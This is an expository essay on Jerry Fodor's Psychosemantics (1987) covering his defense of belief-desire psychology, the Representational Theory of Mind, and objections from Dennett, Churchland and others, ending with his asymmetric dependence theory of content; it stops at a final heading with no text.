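# Jerry Fodor's Psychosemantics (1987) and its defense of belief-desire psychology

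## What Fodor set out to defend in 1987

*Psychosemantics* (1987) is a short book by the American philosopher Jerry Fodor (1935–2017) about the place of beliefs and desires in a science of the mind. Fodor argued that beliefs and desires are real internal states, that they have meaning, and that they cause behavior. Many of his contemporaries disagreed. Some expected a mature science of the mind to do without such states, while others regarded talk of them as a convenient way of describing people that did not require matching states in the head. Fodor traced most of the doubt about such states to what his subtitle calls "the problem of meaning", the difficulty of seeing how a physical state of a brain could be about anything.

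### Explaining people by what they believe and want

Belief-desire psychology, which philosophers also call commonsense or folk psychology, is the practice of explaining and predicting what people do from what they believe and want. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* gives the typical example of John, who walks to the store because he wants milk and believes that the store sells it. This explanation is complete enough for most purposes, and it also supports predictions. If John learns that the store has closed, he will probably stay at home or try somewhere else. If a friend brings him a carton, he loses his reason for going. We can work this out without examining John's brain.

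Published definitions of commonsense psychology differ on what sort of practice it is. Gall (2014), in *Commonsense Psychology*, compared a dozen of them and found at least two ideas. One is that people draw on a body of information about the mind. The other is that they exercise a skill, like a pitcher who can throw a curveball but cannot explain how. Fodor took the first view. He thought people hold an implicit theory of how beliefs, desires and actions interact, even if few of them could write it down. This view carries a risk because a theory, unlike a skill, can turn out to be false.

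Beliefs and desires are propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at something that can be put in a "that" clause. John may believe that the store is open, hope that it is open, or suspect that it is not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes a common division of these states into belief-like and desire-like ones. The words after "that" give the state's content, or what it is about, and this content determines what would make the state true or satisfied. If the store is open, John's belief is true and his hope is fulfilled, because the two states have the same content.

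### The positions Fodor faced

W. V. O. Quine had set the terms of the debate in *Word and Object* (1960). He granted the "practical indispensability" of belief talk in daily life but called it an "essentially dramatic idiom", in which a speaker plays the part of the person under discussion, and he did not think it could lead straightforwardly to real science. Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, quoted both phrases and counted himself among the many philosophers who had sided with Quine and then looked for an indirect way for science to accommodate folk psychology. Quine often treated terms he distrusted this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine*, he denied that they merit a place in an objective account of the world, but did not dismiss them as meaningless.

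Eliminativism goes further, holding that there are no beliefs or desires and that a mature science of the mind will not mention them. Paul Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, called our commonsense conception of the mind a radically false theory and predicted that science would eventually displace both its principles and the things it says exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* traces the idea partly to Wilfrid Sellars, who suggested in 1956 that our conception of the mind may come from a primitive theory we inherit from our culture rather than from direct access to our own inner workings. Sellars thought the theory was correct, but any theory can be refuted, and by 1963 Paul Feyerabend had suggested that this one might prove radically false.

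Stich and Ravenscroft (1993), in *What is Folk Psychology?*, later broke eliminativism into four claims: words such as "belief" and "desire" are terms of a commonsense theory; that theory is seriously mistaken; a mature science will not refer to the states it posits; and those states do not exist. They rightly found the logical relations among these claims unclear, since a theory can be badly wrong about things that exist, as ancient astronomy was about the stars. Fodor accepted that common sense has a theory of the mind but disputed the other three claims.

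Stephen Stich's doubts about belief-desire psychology in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983) arose from the kind of psychology Fodor favored. If mental processes depend only on the form of internal states, as a computer's operations depend only on the form of its symbols, then a science of those processes may not need to refer to what the states mean.

Daniel Dennett's position is harder to place. He called the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires the "intentional stance". According to Bermúdez's *Philosophy of Psychology* (2006), Dennett suggested in his earlier writings that being a believer is just behaving in ways that this strategy usefully explains. Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote a blunter passage from 1987, in which Dennett sums up what he took to be an emerging consensus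 that "strictly speaking, ontologically speaking, there are no such things as beliefs". By 1991 he had moved to what he called mild realism, on which belief talk tracks real patterns in a whole person's behavior without naming any part of the machinery inside. Dennett never doubted that the stance works, but he disagreed with Fodor about what its success shows about the inside of a head.

Fodor opposed all of them by defending intentional realism, the view that beliefs and desires exist, have content and cause behavior. Rey (2018), in *Remembering Jerry Fodor and his work*, reports that Fodor, who taught at MIT from 1959 to 1986, was inspired by the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Hilary Putnam and began a relentless attack on behaviorists and others who denied that psychology studies real inner processes. Fodor was also defending his own theory, proposed in *The Language of Thought*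 (1975), that having an attitude such as a belief or desire is standing in a computational relation to a sentence in an inner code. These inner sentences must have meaning, and if nobody could explain how they do, Fodor's theory would fail along with common-sense psychology.

### The stakes and the thesis

In the preface Fodor wrote that the collapse of commonsense psychology would be "beyond comparison, the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species". Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991) took the title of their review, *Staving Off Catastrophe*, from this passage. Stich and Ravenscroft give examples that illustrate what he had in mind. If there are no wants and no thoughts, it is false that Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation because he wanted to abolish slavery or because he thought it would weaken the Confederacy. Epistemologists have no beliefs to sort into justified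 and unjustified, and therapists cannot help patients by removing irrational ones. These consequences show that the dispute is about more than vocabulary, but they are not evidence that beliefs exist, since a view with ruinous consequences can still be true.

Fodor's thesis on page 16 is more guarded than his preface. He claims that a scientific psychology could bear out common sense explanations based on beliefs and desires, and that we have substantial reason to think so and no reason to doubt it. To vindicate the attitudes, in his sense, is to show that there could be a respectable science that posits states with the properties common sense ascribes to beliefs and desires. He does not say that anyone has finished such a science.

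Jones and colleagues ask why the existence of beliefs and desires should depend on science, since no science recognizes comfortable chairs, Picasso prints or legally binding sales, and nobody concludes that there are none. They answer on Fodor's behalf that the attitudes matter because of their role in causal explanations, and that if no respectable science acknowledges them, those explanations are false, whatever we go on calling real. They add that the critics bear the burden of showing that no such science could exist. Fodor wrote the book as if he agreed, since most of it consists of replies to critics.

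### Three conditions on a theory of the attitudes

A defense of this kind needs a test for whether a given science really does include beliefs and desires or has replaced them with something else. On page 10 Fodor stipulates one. A psychology endorses the attitudes just in case it postulates states that meet three conditions:

1. The states are semantically evaluable, which means that they can be true or false, as beliefs are, or satisfied or frustrated, as desires are.
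2. They have causal powers.
3. The implicit generalizations of commonsense belief-desire psychology are largely true of them.

Hamlet's belief that his uncle killed his father, an example that runs through Fodor's first chapter, meets all three. The belief is true because Claudius did kill the old king, which is a fact about the world outside Hamlet's mind. Other facts, such as that 2 is a prime number, have no bearing on this belief, because its content picks out the one fact that matters. Hamlet's desire for revenge also has a content, and it stays frustrated until the world matches that content. Fodor remarks that almost nothing else is like this; trees, numbers and people are not true or false.

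In common-sense psychology, the environment can cause mental states, and mental states can cause other mental states and behavior. In *Hamlet*, a ghost's story leads Hamlet to suspect Claudius. His belief that Claudius is the killer then makes him believe that somebody killed his father, and it makes him treat his mother, Gertrude, abominably.

The step from "Claudius killed my father" to "somebody killed my father" is an instance of a generalization. A person who believes Fa will, all else being equal, also believe ∃x(Fx), that something is F. Another generalization governs action. If a person wants P, thinks that P will not come about without Q, and thinks that Q is within reach, then, all else being equal, the person tries to bring about Q. Hamlet wants revenge for the murder (P), and he thinks it requires the death of Claudius (Q) only because he believes that Claudius did it. The hedge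 "all else being equal", which philosophers call a ceteris paribus clause, is needed because a competing desire can block the usual result. When Hamlet finds Claudius alone at prayer, he sheathes his sword for fear of sending him to heaven.

The letters in such a generalization stand for contents, and each letter must stand for the same content wherever it appears. The explanation would fail if Hamlet wanted something other than what he thought he could not get without killing Claudius. Because the principles hold for any person and for any P and Q, common sense can cover many cases with few of them.

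Fodor set no threshold for how many of these generalizations must survive. His answer was "Some of it at a minimum; lots of it by preference." He expected psychology to overturn a good deal, as it had already found that much of what is in the mind is unconscious and unlearned. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also did not insist on the exact categories of belief and desire; he was committed to states that have content and figure in causal laws, and left it to research to find out which ones there are. Dennett asked where Fodor would put someone who accepts inner states with both content and causal powers but finds them too unlike beliefs and desires to vindicate common sense. The word "largely" in the third condition, the loosest part of the test, leaves that case undecided.

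Fodor requires that the same state have both the content and the causal power, which the numbered list does not make obvious. Hamlet's belief is true because of how his father died, and that same belief causes his cruelty to Gertrude. On a different theory, events without content cause the cruelty, and an observer attributes the belief afterwards to make sense of it. That theory includes both causes and contents but assigns them to different things, so by Fodor's standard it does not endorse the attitudes. Dennett's early view fails Fodor's standard for this reason.

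Some philosophers object that causal powers and truth belong to different things. Hamlet's believing is an event that causes other events, while truth belongs to the proposition he believes. Fodor replies in a note that they may rephrase the condition to say that a state is true when it has a true proposition as its object. The puzzle remains, since it is no less strange for a brain state to have a proposition as its object than for it to be true.

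It may not be enough for attitudes to have content and cause behavior, since their content might play no part in what they cause. A shouted warning has meaning and can set off an avalanche, but any noise as loud would have done the same. Bogdan (1989), in *Does Semantics Run the Psyche?*, presents Fodor's position as the stronger claim that an attitude causes what it does in virtue of its content, or more exactly in virtue of an inner structure that reflects its content. Fodor's own evidence that content makes a difference is that trains of thought so often parallel arguments. For example, Hamlet's belief about Claudius causes his belief that there was a killer, and is also a good reason for it.

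### The plan of the book

The first chapter argues that the attitudes are worth keeping, chiefly because everyday predictions based on them succeed. It also introduces the Representational Theory of Mind (RTM), which Fodor thought could vindicate the attitudes. According to RTM, thinking is a causal sequence of internal symbols. Each of the next three chapters addresses one charge.

Chapter 2, "Individualism and Supervenience", concerns how the content of beliefs depends on the environment. Two people could be alike atom for atom and yet have beliefs with different contents because their surroundings differ. A science that classifies states by their causal powers would then seem to have no use for content. Chapter 3, "Meaning Holism", takes up the doctrine that the content of a belief depends on everything else its owner believes. If it did, hardly any two people would share a belief, and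 no generalization about what believers of P tend to do would cover more than one of them. Chapter 4, "Meaning and the World Order", deals with the suspicion that meaning has no place in a physical world. Fodor tries to state, in purely causal terms, conditions under which a symbol in the head is about something outside it.

An appendix, "Why There Still Has to Be a Language of Thought", follows a brief epilogue and gives three arguments that beliefs and desires must have a structure like that of sentences. Dennett thought Fodor was right to separate these arguments from the main one, because they are independent of it. A reader could accept that beliefs are real, have content and act as causes, and still doubt that anyone thinks in an inner language.

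## The argument that belief-desire psychology works

In "The Persistence of the Attitudes", the first chapter of *Psychosemantics*, Fodor argues that belief-desire psychology is worth saving because its predictions usually come true, it has the depth of a serious theory, and we have nothing to put in its place. He then describes the science that he thinks could vindicate it.

### A lecture in Arizona

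A stranger in Arizona telephones Fodor's office in New York and asks whether he would like to lecture there next Tuesday. Fodor accepts and says he will be at the airport on the 3 p.m. flight. Several days later, Fodor gets off the plane in Arizona and the stranger is there to meet him. The stranger inferred from the sounds on the telephone that Fodor intended to be on that flight, and inferred from this intention that Fodor would do whatever it took to get there, barring mechanical failures and acts of God.

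Fodor stresses how little else the host had to go on. The host did not know Fodor and controlled none of the things that might have interfered. If Fodor had failed to appear, the airline would most likely have been to blame. Mechanics is our best science of middle-sized objects, but it is no help in predicting where Fodor's body will be next Thursday, and the practical way to find out is to ask him.

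Fodor gives no success rate for the theory and says that nobody could. He thinks we underrate it because its failures are public and dramatic, while its successes are too common to notice. His opponents mostly agree that it works. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) observes that everyone in the dispute, from Fodor to Paul Churchland, accepts that belief-desire psychology predicts people reliably. Anyone can predict that a person will duck when a brick comes at him, but it would be hopeless to predict this by tracing the light from brick to eye and the signals from eye to muscle. Gall questions the airport example on other grounds, finding it remarkable that Fodor sees a gap between the promise and the arrival that a theory has to bridge. The host does not seem to be working anything out, which is why Fodor has to say that the theory is implicit.

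### Hermia's mistake

Fodor's other main example is a prediction that fails. In *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, Hermia falls asleep in a wood near her lover, Lysander, and wakes to find him gone. She accuses Demetrius, who also wants to marry her, of murder. Fodor reconstructs her reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Lysander has often told Hermia that he loves her, and what people say they feel is usually a good guide to what they feel. So he loves her.
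2. If he loves her, he wishes her well, and he would not choose to leave her alone at night in a wood where there may be lions.
3. He has gone. So he did not go by choice, and he has probably come to harm.
4. Demetrius is his rival, and rivals do not wish each other well. Demetrius also believes that he cannot win Hermia while Lysander lives.
5. People try to bring about what they think their goals require, and they usually succeed. So Demetrius has probably killed Lysander.

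The last step uses the same rule that explained Hamlet's designs on Claudius. Demetrius wants to win Hermia (P) and thinks this requires Lysander's death (Q).

Hermia is wrong, because Lysander is alive. A fairy has put a love potion on his eyes, and he has left her to pursue another woman. She wrongly assumed that he still loves her, but the rules she applied to him still hold. Lovers do not normally abandon each other in dangerous woods, and "normally" excludes cases involving magic potions. The audience, who know about the potion, use the same rules to understand why she suspects Demetrius. A theory that failed this way most of the time would be in trouble, but we should expect any theory that applies to a messy world to fail occasionally because of an identifiable outside cause.

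The example also shows what Fodor means by depth. In a deep theory, as he sees it, the generalizations describe how unobservable causes interact. Hermia relies on something like "rivals prefer each other's discomfiture", which does not mention behavior and yields a prediction only when combined with other assumptions about beliefs, preferences and opportunities. She does not rely on a rule that rivals kill each other, since nothing like that is true. Folk weather lore, by contrast, predicts good weather in the morning directly from a red sky at night, and it does not work very well.

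Churchland agrees with Fodor about this structure. *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* lists several laws of commonsense psychology, and one is close to Hermia's rule: if x desires that p, believes that if q then p, and is able to bring about q, then, barring conflicting desires or preferred strategies, x brings about q. (In Churchland's law q is sufficient for p, while in Fodor's rule Q is only necessary for P, since killing Lysander would not guarantee Demetrius a wife.) Churchland compares such laws with the law that a body of mass m under a net force f accelerates at f/m. The two kinds of law have the same form, except that the physical law generalizes over numbers and the psychological one over propositions. Since a false theory can also have this kind of depth, depth cannot settle the dispute.

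### The charge that the rules are empty

All of these rules contain the hedge "all else being equal", and some philosophers have argued that this hedge makes the rules worthless. Take the rule that a person who says "I'll be at your airport on the 3 p.m. flight" intends to be there. Without the hedge, the rule is false, because the speaker may be lying, talking in his sleep, or giving an example of a false sentence. He may also speak only Urdu and have produced the English sounds by accident. If we add "all else being equal" to cover these cases, the rule seems to say that he intends to be there unless he doesn't, which is vacuous because nothing could refute it.

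Fodor replies first that empty rules could not yield predictions that so often come true. He then points out that generalizations in geology have exceptions too. A meandering river erodes its outside bank, but not if it freezes or dries up, or if somebody builds a dam or lines the bank with concrete. Nobody concludes that the geologist's generalization means "a meandering river erodes its outside bank unless it doesn't". Fodor reads it as a claim about every situation that the laws of nature permit and in which geology's idealizations hold. It therefore rules out a river that meets those idealizations and does not erode its outside bank.

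The philosopher Donald Davidson had argued that a real science still differs from belief-desire psychology because it can in principle replace its hedges with a full list of exceptions. Fodor answers that only basic physics meets this standard. Geologists cannot list the exceptions to their own generalization in geological terms, since geology's vocabulary doesn't cover events such as somebody building a dam. The explanation of an exception usually comes from another science, as when a current fails to run because the terminals have oxidized, or a man fails to recognize familiar objects because he has had a stroke.

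The comparison shows that hedged rules are acceptable in general, but Fodor says it is "a long story" how they manage to be informative, and he does not explain it. Whether they are informative depends largely on whether we can find out that something interfered without relying on the failed prediction itself. A geologist can see that a river has frozen without looking at its banks. *What Was I Thinking?* (De Brigard, 2007) gives a similar everyday case, in which a friend promises to meet you at three but forgets. You can ask him, recall that he kept last Wednesday's appointment, and see whether he keeps the next one. The hedge would be empty only if his absence were the sole evidence that anything had gone wrong.

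### Doing without it

To connect the telephone call with the arrival without psychology, we would need to classify Fodor's utterance as one type of event and his arrival as another, and find a generalization connecting them that is at least roughly true and also covers cases that have not come up. Fodor says that the only vocabulary we know of that allows this is psychology's. The generalization is that people mostly do what they say they will do, and we identify both saying something and meeting someone at an airport in psychological terms. Even "word" is a psychological category in his view, since the utterances of a given word share no acoustic property that other sounds lack. He thought this was why nobody could build a typewriter that takes dictation. Dictation software now exists, though its success does not by itself supply an acoustic definition of a word.

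Behaviorists hoped to replace actions with bodily movements and then find laws relating those movements to the environment. They never found such laws, and Fodor accepts the usual explanation. The burnt child avoids the fire, but which movements count as avoiding it depends on where the child and the fire are. A finished physics would cover the child's movements, but it would describe them as the motions of particles, without using the category of a child.

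Fodor adds that it would not matter much if psychology were dispensable in principle. Geology may be too, since every river is a physical object, but this gives us no reason to stop believing in rivers. It matters more whether we can in fact do without belief-desire psychology, and Fodor thinks we cannot. He says of the attitudes that "we can't give them up because we don't know how to," and concludes that we had better try to hold on to them.

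### How a machine could have beliefs that cause other beliefs

Fodor relies on RTM, his theory of inner symbols, to show that the attitudes can be saved. He considers it the only scientific belief-desire psychology available and probably close to true. One of its two claims is about attitudes. It pairs each attitude that an organism can take toward a proposition P with a computational relation, R, and with a mental representation, or inner symbol, whose meaning is P. The organism has the attitude exactly when it stands in R to that symbol.

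In Fodor's cruder version, to believe that it is going to rain is to have a symbol that means *it is going to rain* in your "belief box", and to hope that it is going to rain is to have the same symbol in your "hope box". He credits this way of talking to the philosopher Stephen Schiffer. The boxes stand for the different causal roles of belief and hope, not for places in the brain. For example, believing it will rain makes you look for an umbrella, but merely hoping for rain does not.

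Fodor claims that mental processes are causal sequences of tokenings of mental representations. To token a symbol is to produce a particular occurrence of it, called a token. When someone thinks "It's going to rain; so I'll go indoors", a token that means *it's going to rain* causes, in the right way, a token that means *I'll go indoors*.

Fodor considers his best argument for RTM to be that nearly all psychological research on thinking at the time assumed some version of it. A philosophically more important argument concerns a puzzle about thought. One belief often causes another that it also supports, as with Hamlet's two beliefs about the murder, but causes are physical, and physical mechanisms do not respond to meanings. Earlier theories held that one thought leads to the next by association, and Fodor says that nobody ever managed to explain a rational train of thought that way.

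A solution came from computers, in which a symbol's syntax links its meaning to its effects. Fodor compares syntax to shape, though in real computers the "shapes" are electromagnetic states. Shape can determine what a symbol does, much as a key's geometry determines which locks it opens. Modern logicians had also shown that, within limits, rules about shape can match relations of meaning. Suppose a machine stores the string "Killed(Claudius, father)" and has a rule for strings of this form that tells it to copy the string, replace the first name with "x", and write "∃x" at the front. It produces "∃x Killed(x, father)". The machine has responded only to the arrangement of marks, but the new string means that somebody killed the father, which must be true if the original is.

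If the brain works like this, we can explain how thoughts have physical causes and still make sense together. Fodor called the idea "perfectly terrific", and it removes one reason for thinking that no science could include states with both content and causal powers. The idea does not explain what gives the symbols their meanings, since the same machine would shuffle the same marks if "Claudius" named somebody else or nobody.

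Fodor also limits what RTM has to explain. He grants that some attitudes may have no matching inner symbol, as with a chess program that reliably brings its queen out early without containing an instruction to do so. He also grants that many symbols in the nervous system may match no attitude. In his view, RTM has to hold only for its core cases, in which a thought is an episode in a mental process. He compares this to chemists' identification of water with H₂O, which the impurities in the Charles River do not refute because it is meant for pure samples.

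A broader difficulty is that a theory of rationality has to explain the inferences people really make, including those that produce science. Fodor concedes in a note that no such theory will be available "by this time next week". In *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* (1991), Dennett recalls how pessimistic Fodor had been about this in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). There Fodor argued that science succeeds where it can isolate simple parts that behave much the same alone as they do within the whole, and that the processes by which we settle what to believe have no such parts. Dennett takes this to imply that there can be no science of the central mind. If so, the psychology Fodor was counting on to vindicate belief could explain little about how most beliefs arise.

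### From success to truth

De Brigard sets out the argument that many readers have found in Fodor's chapter: commonsense psychology is a successful theory, and successful theories are true, so commonsense psychology is true. Defenders of the step from success to truth usually say that long-running success would otherwise be a miracle. But engineers still use Newton's mechanics for most purposes, as Dennett notes in *Real Patterns*, although Einstein's is more accurate. A theory can evidently succeed because it is close enough to the truth for the job at hand.

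Fodor acknowledges a related gap in the second note to the chapter, where he remarks that it is "not obvious why a theory couldn't be both indispensable and false". He could have closed the gap by holding that a theory's truth is just its usefulness in practice, but he says he would not want to save the attitudes that way. In his 1988 review, Dennett made this gap his main complaint about the chapter. Quine, Churchland and Dennett himself had all acknowledged how useful belief talk is, but they had not seen an argument from its usefulness to the reality of beliefs as inner causes. Instead, they found a proposal to hold on to the attitudes and see what happens.

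Dennett thought the proposal was scientifically a good one. Geneticists had made great progress by treating Mendel's genes as real items spelled out in DNA, and only then discovered how badly the classical gene fits the molecular details. Psychologists could likewise treat beliefs as real and retreat later if they had to. But Fodor wanted realism to be more than a working hypothesis.

In a later paper, Dennett explains how belief-desire psychology could succeed without sentences in the head. He printed several frames of 900 dots, each showing a row of black bars. For one set, a program printed alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, then added random errors. For another, it scattered dots thickly around five points and thinly between them, then repeatedly picked a small group of dots and turned them all to the majority color. This gradually produced sharp edges that were not in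 the original scatter. The two results look much alike, and someone betting on the next dot could profit from the pattern in either.

Fodor explains our success in predicting people from their beliefs in the first way, by a clean pattern of inner symbols partly hidden by noise. Dennett and Churchland prefer the second explanation. They think that what goes on in the brain is much less sharply divided than our reports of it, and that the sharp divisions come from having to put it into separate words. The Arizona host's success is equally good evidence for both explanations. Dennett concludes that Fodor's realism and Churchland's eliminativism both go well beyond the evidence. That seems right about the everyday evidence, so Fodor's case has to rest on RTM and the research that supports it.

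### Predictable because we keep our word

The success of prediction in the airport case may also owe less to the theory than to people making themselves predictable. McGeer (2015), in *Mind-making practices*, argues that commonsense psychology is mainly a way of forming and regulating our own minds by shared norms, and that our skill at predicting others is a by-product. She compares it to chess. Someone who learns the game learns to make her own moves fit its rules and strategies, which lets her understand what other players are doing. If an opponent makes a nonsensical move, the player tells him that one of them has made a mistake, rather than trying to work out what strange rules he must be following.

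Fodor's trip fits this account well. He had said he would come, and he knew that people who say so are supposed to come. If he had stayed at home, his host would have wanted an apology or an excuse, and would not have revised his theory of human behavior. Fodor stresses that the two men were strangers, but they shared the customs of academic invitations. The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki defends a similar view under the name "mindshaping". As Cognition and Culture's *Could mindshaping be the bedrock of human social cognition?* describes it, the members of a group make one another's minds more alike, which makes it feasible for them to work out what others are thinking.

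McGeer claims some evidence for her account. We are worse at understanding people from very different cultures, as we would expect if prediction depends on shared norms. Autistic people often find others hard to understand, and others find them just as hard to understand, which is puzzling if non-autistic people have a good general theory of minds. Animals are a problem for her account, because squirrels don't make or keep promises, yet we can still tell that one runs up a tree because it fears the dog. She replies that any creature that behaves flexibly and survives will roughly fit the basic norms of rationality without trying to, and that we predict such creatures much less well than we predict each other.

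If McGeer is right, belief-desire psychology succeeds partly because of our own practices, so its success is weaker evidence that we have discovered how minds work independently of those practices. Her account still implies that people have beliefs and desires, since it says they regulate them. And a man who promises by telephone to fly somewhere on Tuesday, and does, still needs something in his head that lasts from the call to the flight.

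### Churchland's charges

Churchland grants that commonsense psychology has had real success, but he thinks its defenders look only at what it does well. *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* makes three charges against commonsense psychology, one of which is that it leaves much unexplained, including mental illness, sleep, creative imagination, memory, and how we catch a fly ball on the run. Learning is the worst case, because if learning consists in handling beliefs, it is hard to see how an infant could learn to handle them.

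He also argues that belief-desire psychology has stagnated. People once explained the wind by its anger and the sea by its fury, and they have since had to give up such explanations for everything except the higher animals. Even there, he says, we are hardly better at explaining one another than Sophocles was, so the theory has barely advanced in some twenty-five centuries and still has a long list of unsolved problems. Finally, he argues that the theory is isolated, because physics, chemistry, evolutionary theory and neuroscience are merging into a single account of human beings, and beliefs and desires show no sign of fitting into it. He concludes, fairly modestly, that the theory is a serious candidate for elimination.

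De Brigard answers that the list of failures is unfair because commonsense psychology developed to explain what people do, not to explain dreaming or how we judge the flight of a ball. This reply works well for sleep but less well for memory and learning, which we do explain in terms of what people believe. On isolation, he points out that biology and economics do not reduce neatly to lower-level sciences either, and nobody thinks they have failed. He also compares the theory's lack of change to that of basic arithmetic, which has stayed the same because it works. Churchland had anticipated something like this, writing that a perfect theory has no need to develop but that commonsense psychology is far from perfect.

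Fodor concedes that commonsense psychology has made little progress since Homer. But while it may be implicit science, nobody uses it to do research, so he argues that we should judge its progress by the explicit science that adopts its central ideas. He finds a great deal of progress there: some knowledge of memory, perception and language, and above all the beginnings of an answer to how a mechanism could be rational.

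The answer works only if the new science has adopted beliefs and desires, and Churchland also warned about this. He imagines an alchemist who, faced with modern chemistry, insists that "being ensouled by mercury" is an abstract state of matter, defined by such features as shininess and melting under heat, which chemistry cannot displace. This defense would have preserved a bad theory, even though it sounds reasonable. Chemistry's progress did not support alchemy, because chemists kept so little of it. Fodor can claim the successes of cognitive psychology for common sense only if the inner symbols it posits have the contents and most of the effects that we ordinarily ascribe to beliefs. The computer model by itself does not give those symbols any content.

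## How thoughts get their meaning: asymmetric dependence and its critics

Chapters 2 and 3 of *Psychosemantics* narrow down what could give inner symbols their content. Chapter 2 starts from Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours, with a double of each of us, except that its rivers contain a look-alike compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. When you and your double both think "water is wet", H₂O makes your thought true and XYZ makes your double's thought true, so the thoughts differ in content although your brains do not. Since a science that classifies people by their causal powers must treat you both alike, Fodor proposed that psychology use "narrow content", a function from contexts to ordinary contents. The same function gives a thought about H₂O on Earth and a thought about XYZ on Twin Earth. Jones and colleagues reply that narrow content seems to fail Fodor's own first condition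 on beliefs because, as he admits, it is not true or false until we add a context.

Chapter 3 attacks a strong form of meaning holism, which holds that everything a person considers relevant to a belief's truth helps determine its content. On this view, two opera lovers who disagree about whose opinions count could not both believe that Callas was better than Tebaldi. Jacob (2020) says in *Coping with informational atomism* that Fodor also thought holism led to relativism. Jones and colleagues reply to Fodor that nobody holds such an extreme view, and that psychology could survive a milder one, which says that people share a belief if their surrounding beliefs are broadly similar.

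In rejecting holism, Fodor also rejected the popular idea that thoughts get their content from their causal relations to other thoughts. He therefore had to explain content by relations between symbols and the world, which had to fix the meaning of each symbol separately. Fodor was even prepared to accept that a creature's whole mental life might consist of the thought that three is a prime number.

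### The Crude Causal Theory

Fodor thought that physicists would one day complete their list of the basic properties of things, and that spin and charge might be on it but aboutness would not. He concluded that "If aboutness is real, it must be really something else." In chapter 4 he therefore looks for conditions, stated without words like "means" or "refers", that would be enough to make one thing about another. He needs them only for the simple, non-logical symbols of the inner code, since logicians already had methods for deriving a complex sentence's meaning from its parts. He doesn't claim that the conditions are necessary, so symbols such as a mental plus sign could get their meaning in some other way.

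The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces recent causal theories of meaning to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe, published ten years before *Psychosemantics*. Stampe asked what makes a photograph a picture of Judy and not of her identical twin, Trudy. The photograph resembles both women equally, so likeness can't be the answer. It is a picture of Judy because she played the right part in producing it.

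Fodor begins with what he calls the Crude Causal Theory, on which a symbol expresses a property if, as a matter of natural law, all and only instances of the property cause tokens of the symbol. The inner symbol "horse" would then mean *horse* because all horses, and only horses, cause it. But most horses, including those of ancient Athens, have never caused a thought in anyone now alive. Other things also cause "horse", such as a cow seen on a dark night.

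The cow raises the disjunction problem, which Fodor named in a 1984 paper called "Semantics, Wisconsin Style". Suppose we drop the word "only" and let a symbol mean whatever causes it. Since horses and some cows cause "horse", the symbol means *horse or cow*. But then a person who looks at a cow and thinks "horse" is right, because the animal is a horse or a cow. The same reasoning applies to any other cause, so nobody could ever make a mistake. The problem also arises when nobody is mistaken, because a thought about horses can cause a thought about cows, and we don't want "cow" to mean *cow or thought about a horse*.

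Others had tried to solve the problem by picking out a situation in which only the right things cause the symbol. Fred Dretske proposed the period in which a person learns to use it. Fodor objected that a cow in poor light would also have triggered "horse" during the training if one had been there, so we could equally say that the pupil learned a symbol for *horse or cow*. We could rule this out by citing what the teacher meant to teach, but the teacher's intentions have content, which is what the theory has to explain.

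### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution compares the causes with one another. Cows cause "horse" only because we mistake them for horses, and we can do this only if "horse" is already connected to horses. The connection between horses and "horse" does not depend on cows in the same way. Two counterfactuals, or statements about what would happen if things were different, express this:

1. If cows did not cause "horse" tokens, horses still would.
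2. If horses did not cause "horse" tokens, cows would not either.

Someone who mistakes a cow in a dark field for a horse applies her symbol "horse" to a cow. If her eyesight improved until she never made this mistake, cows would no longer trigger the symbol, but horses still would. If the symbol instead responded to teapots and had nothing to do with horses, a cow in a dark field would no longer trigger it. The cow's power to cause the symbol depends on the horse's power, but not the other way round, so the symbol means *horse* and the cow produces a false thought. Fodor called this relation asymmetric dependence. He defined it in terms of causal connections and how they would change, without mentioning what the symbol means.

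The asymmetric dependence has to hold at a given moment, not just in the symbol's history. Pavlov's dog salivates at a bell because food once made it salivate, but salivation does not mean *food*. Once the dog has learned to respond to the bell, that response does not have to vanish as soon as food stops making the dog salivate.

### Horses no one meets

Fodor handles the horses of ancient Athens by saying that they would have caused "horse" tokens under the right conditions. Those conditions are hard to specify without saying "if somebody had recognized them as horses". For a color such as red, he appeals to psychophysics, the science of how physical stimuli affect perception. If something red is in front of you, the light is good, and your eyes are open and working, you will think "red", and we can describe all these conditions in physical terms.

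This does not work for horses, because someone with perfect eyesight may lack the concept of a horse, or for protons, which nobody can see. Fodor's answer for protons has three steps. Physics describes an experiment in which a proton leaves a visible trace, such as a red mark on a photographic plate. Psychophysics describes the conditions under which an observer will register the mark. Something in the observer's head then leads from the mark to a token of "proton".

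In a physicist, that last step is an inference that relies on a lot of theory. Fodor can't mention the inference in his account of meaning, because inferences and theories themselves have content. He says he needs only some mechanism, "as it were, a computer between the sensorium and the belief box", that reliably produces "proton" in response to traces that protons have caused. The physicist's theory connects the symbol to protons, but the theory's content does not help determine what the symbol means. Fodor can therefore admit that we need theories to detect most things and still avoid holism, since on his view a person who thinks that protons are alive can still have the concept of a proton.

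On page 126 Fodor puts these parts together. For a symbol "A" to express the property A, it is enough that the following hold as a matter of natural law:

1. All A's cause "A" tokens when they are responsible for psychophysical traces and the organism is in the best position to perceive those traces.
2. If things that are not A's cause "A" tokens, their doing so depends asymmetrically on A's causing them.

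Fodor called this account the Slightly Less Crude Causal Theory. Dennett doubted that it avoids all talk of purposes, since it relies on "intact" organisms and "optimal" conditions, and it is hard to define an intact eye without saying what eyes are for.

### A donkey, a glass of water and a god

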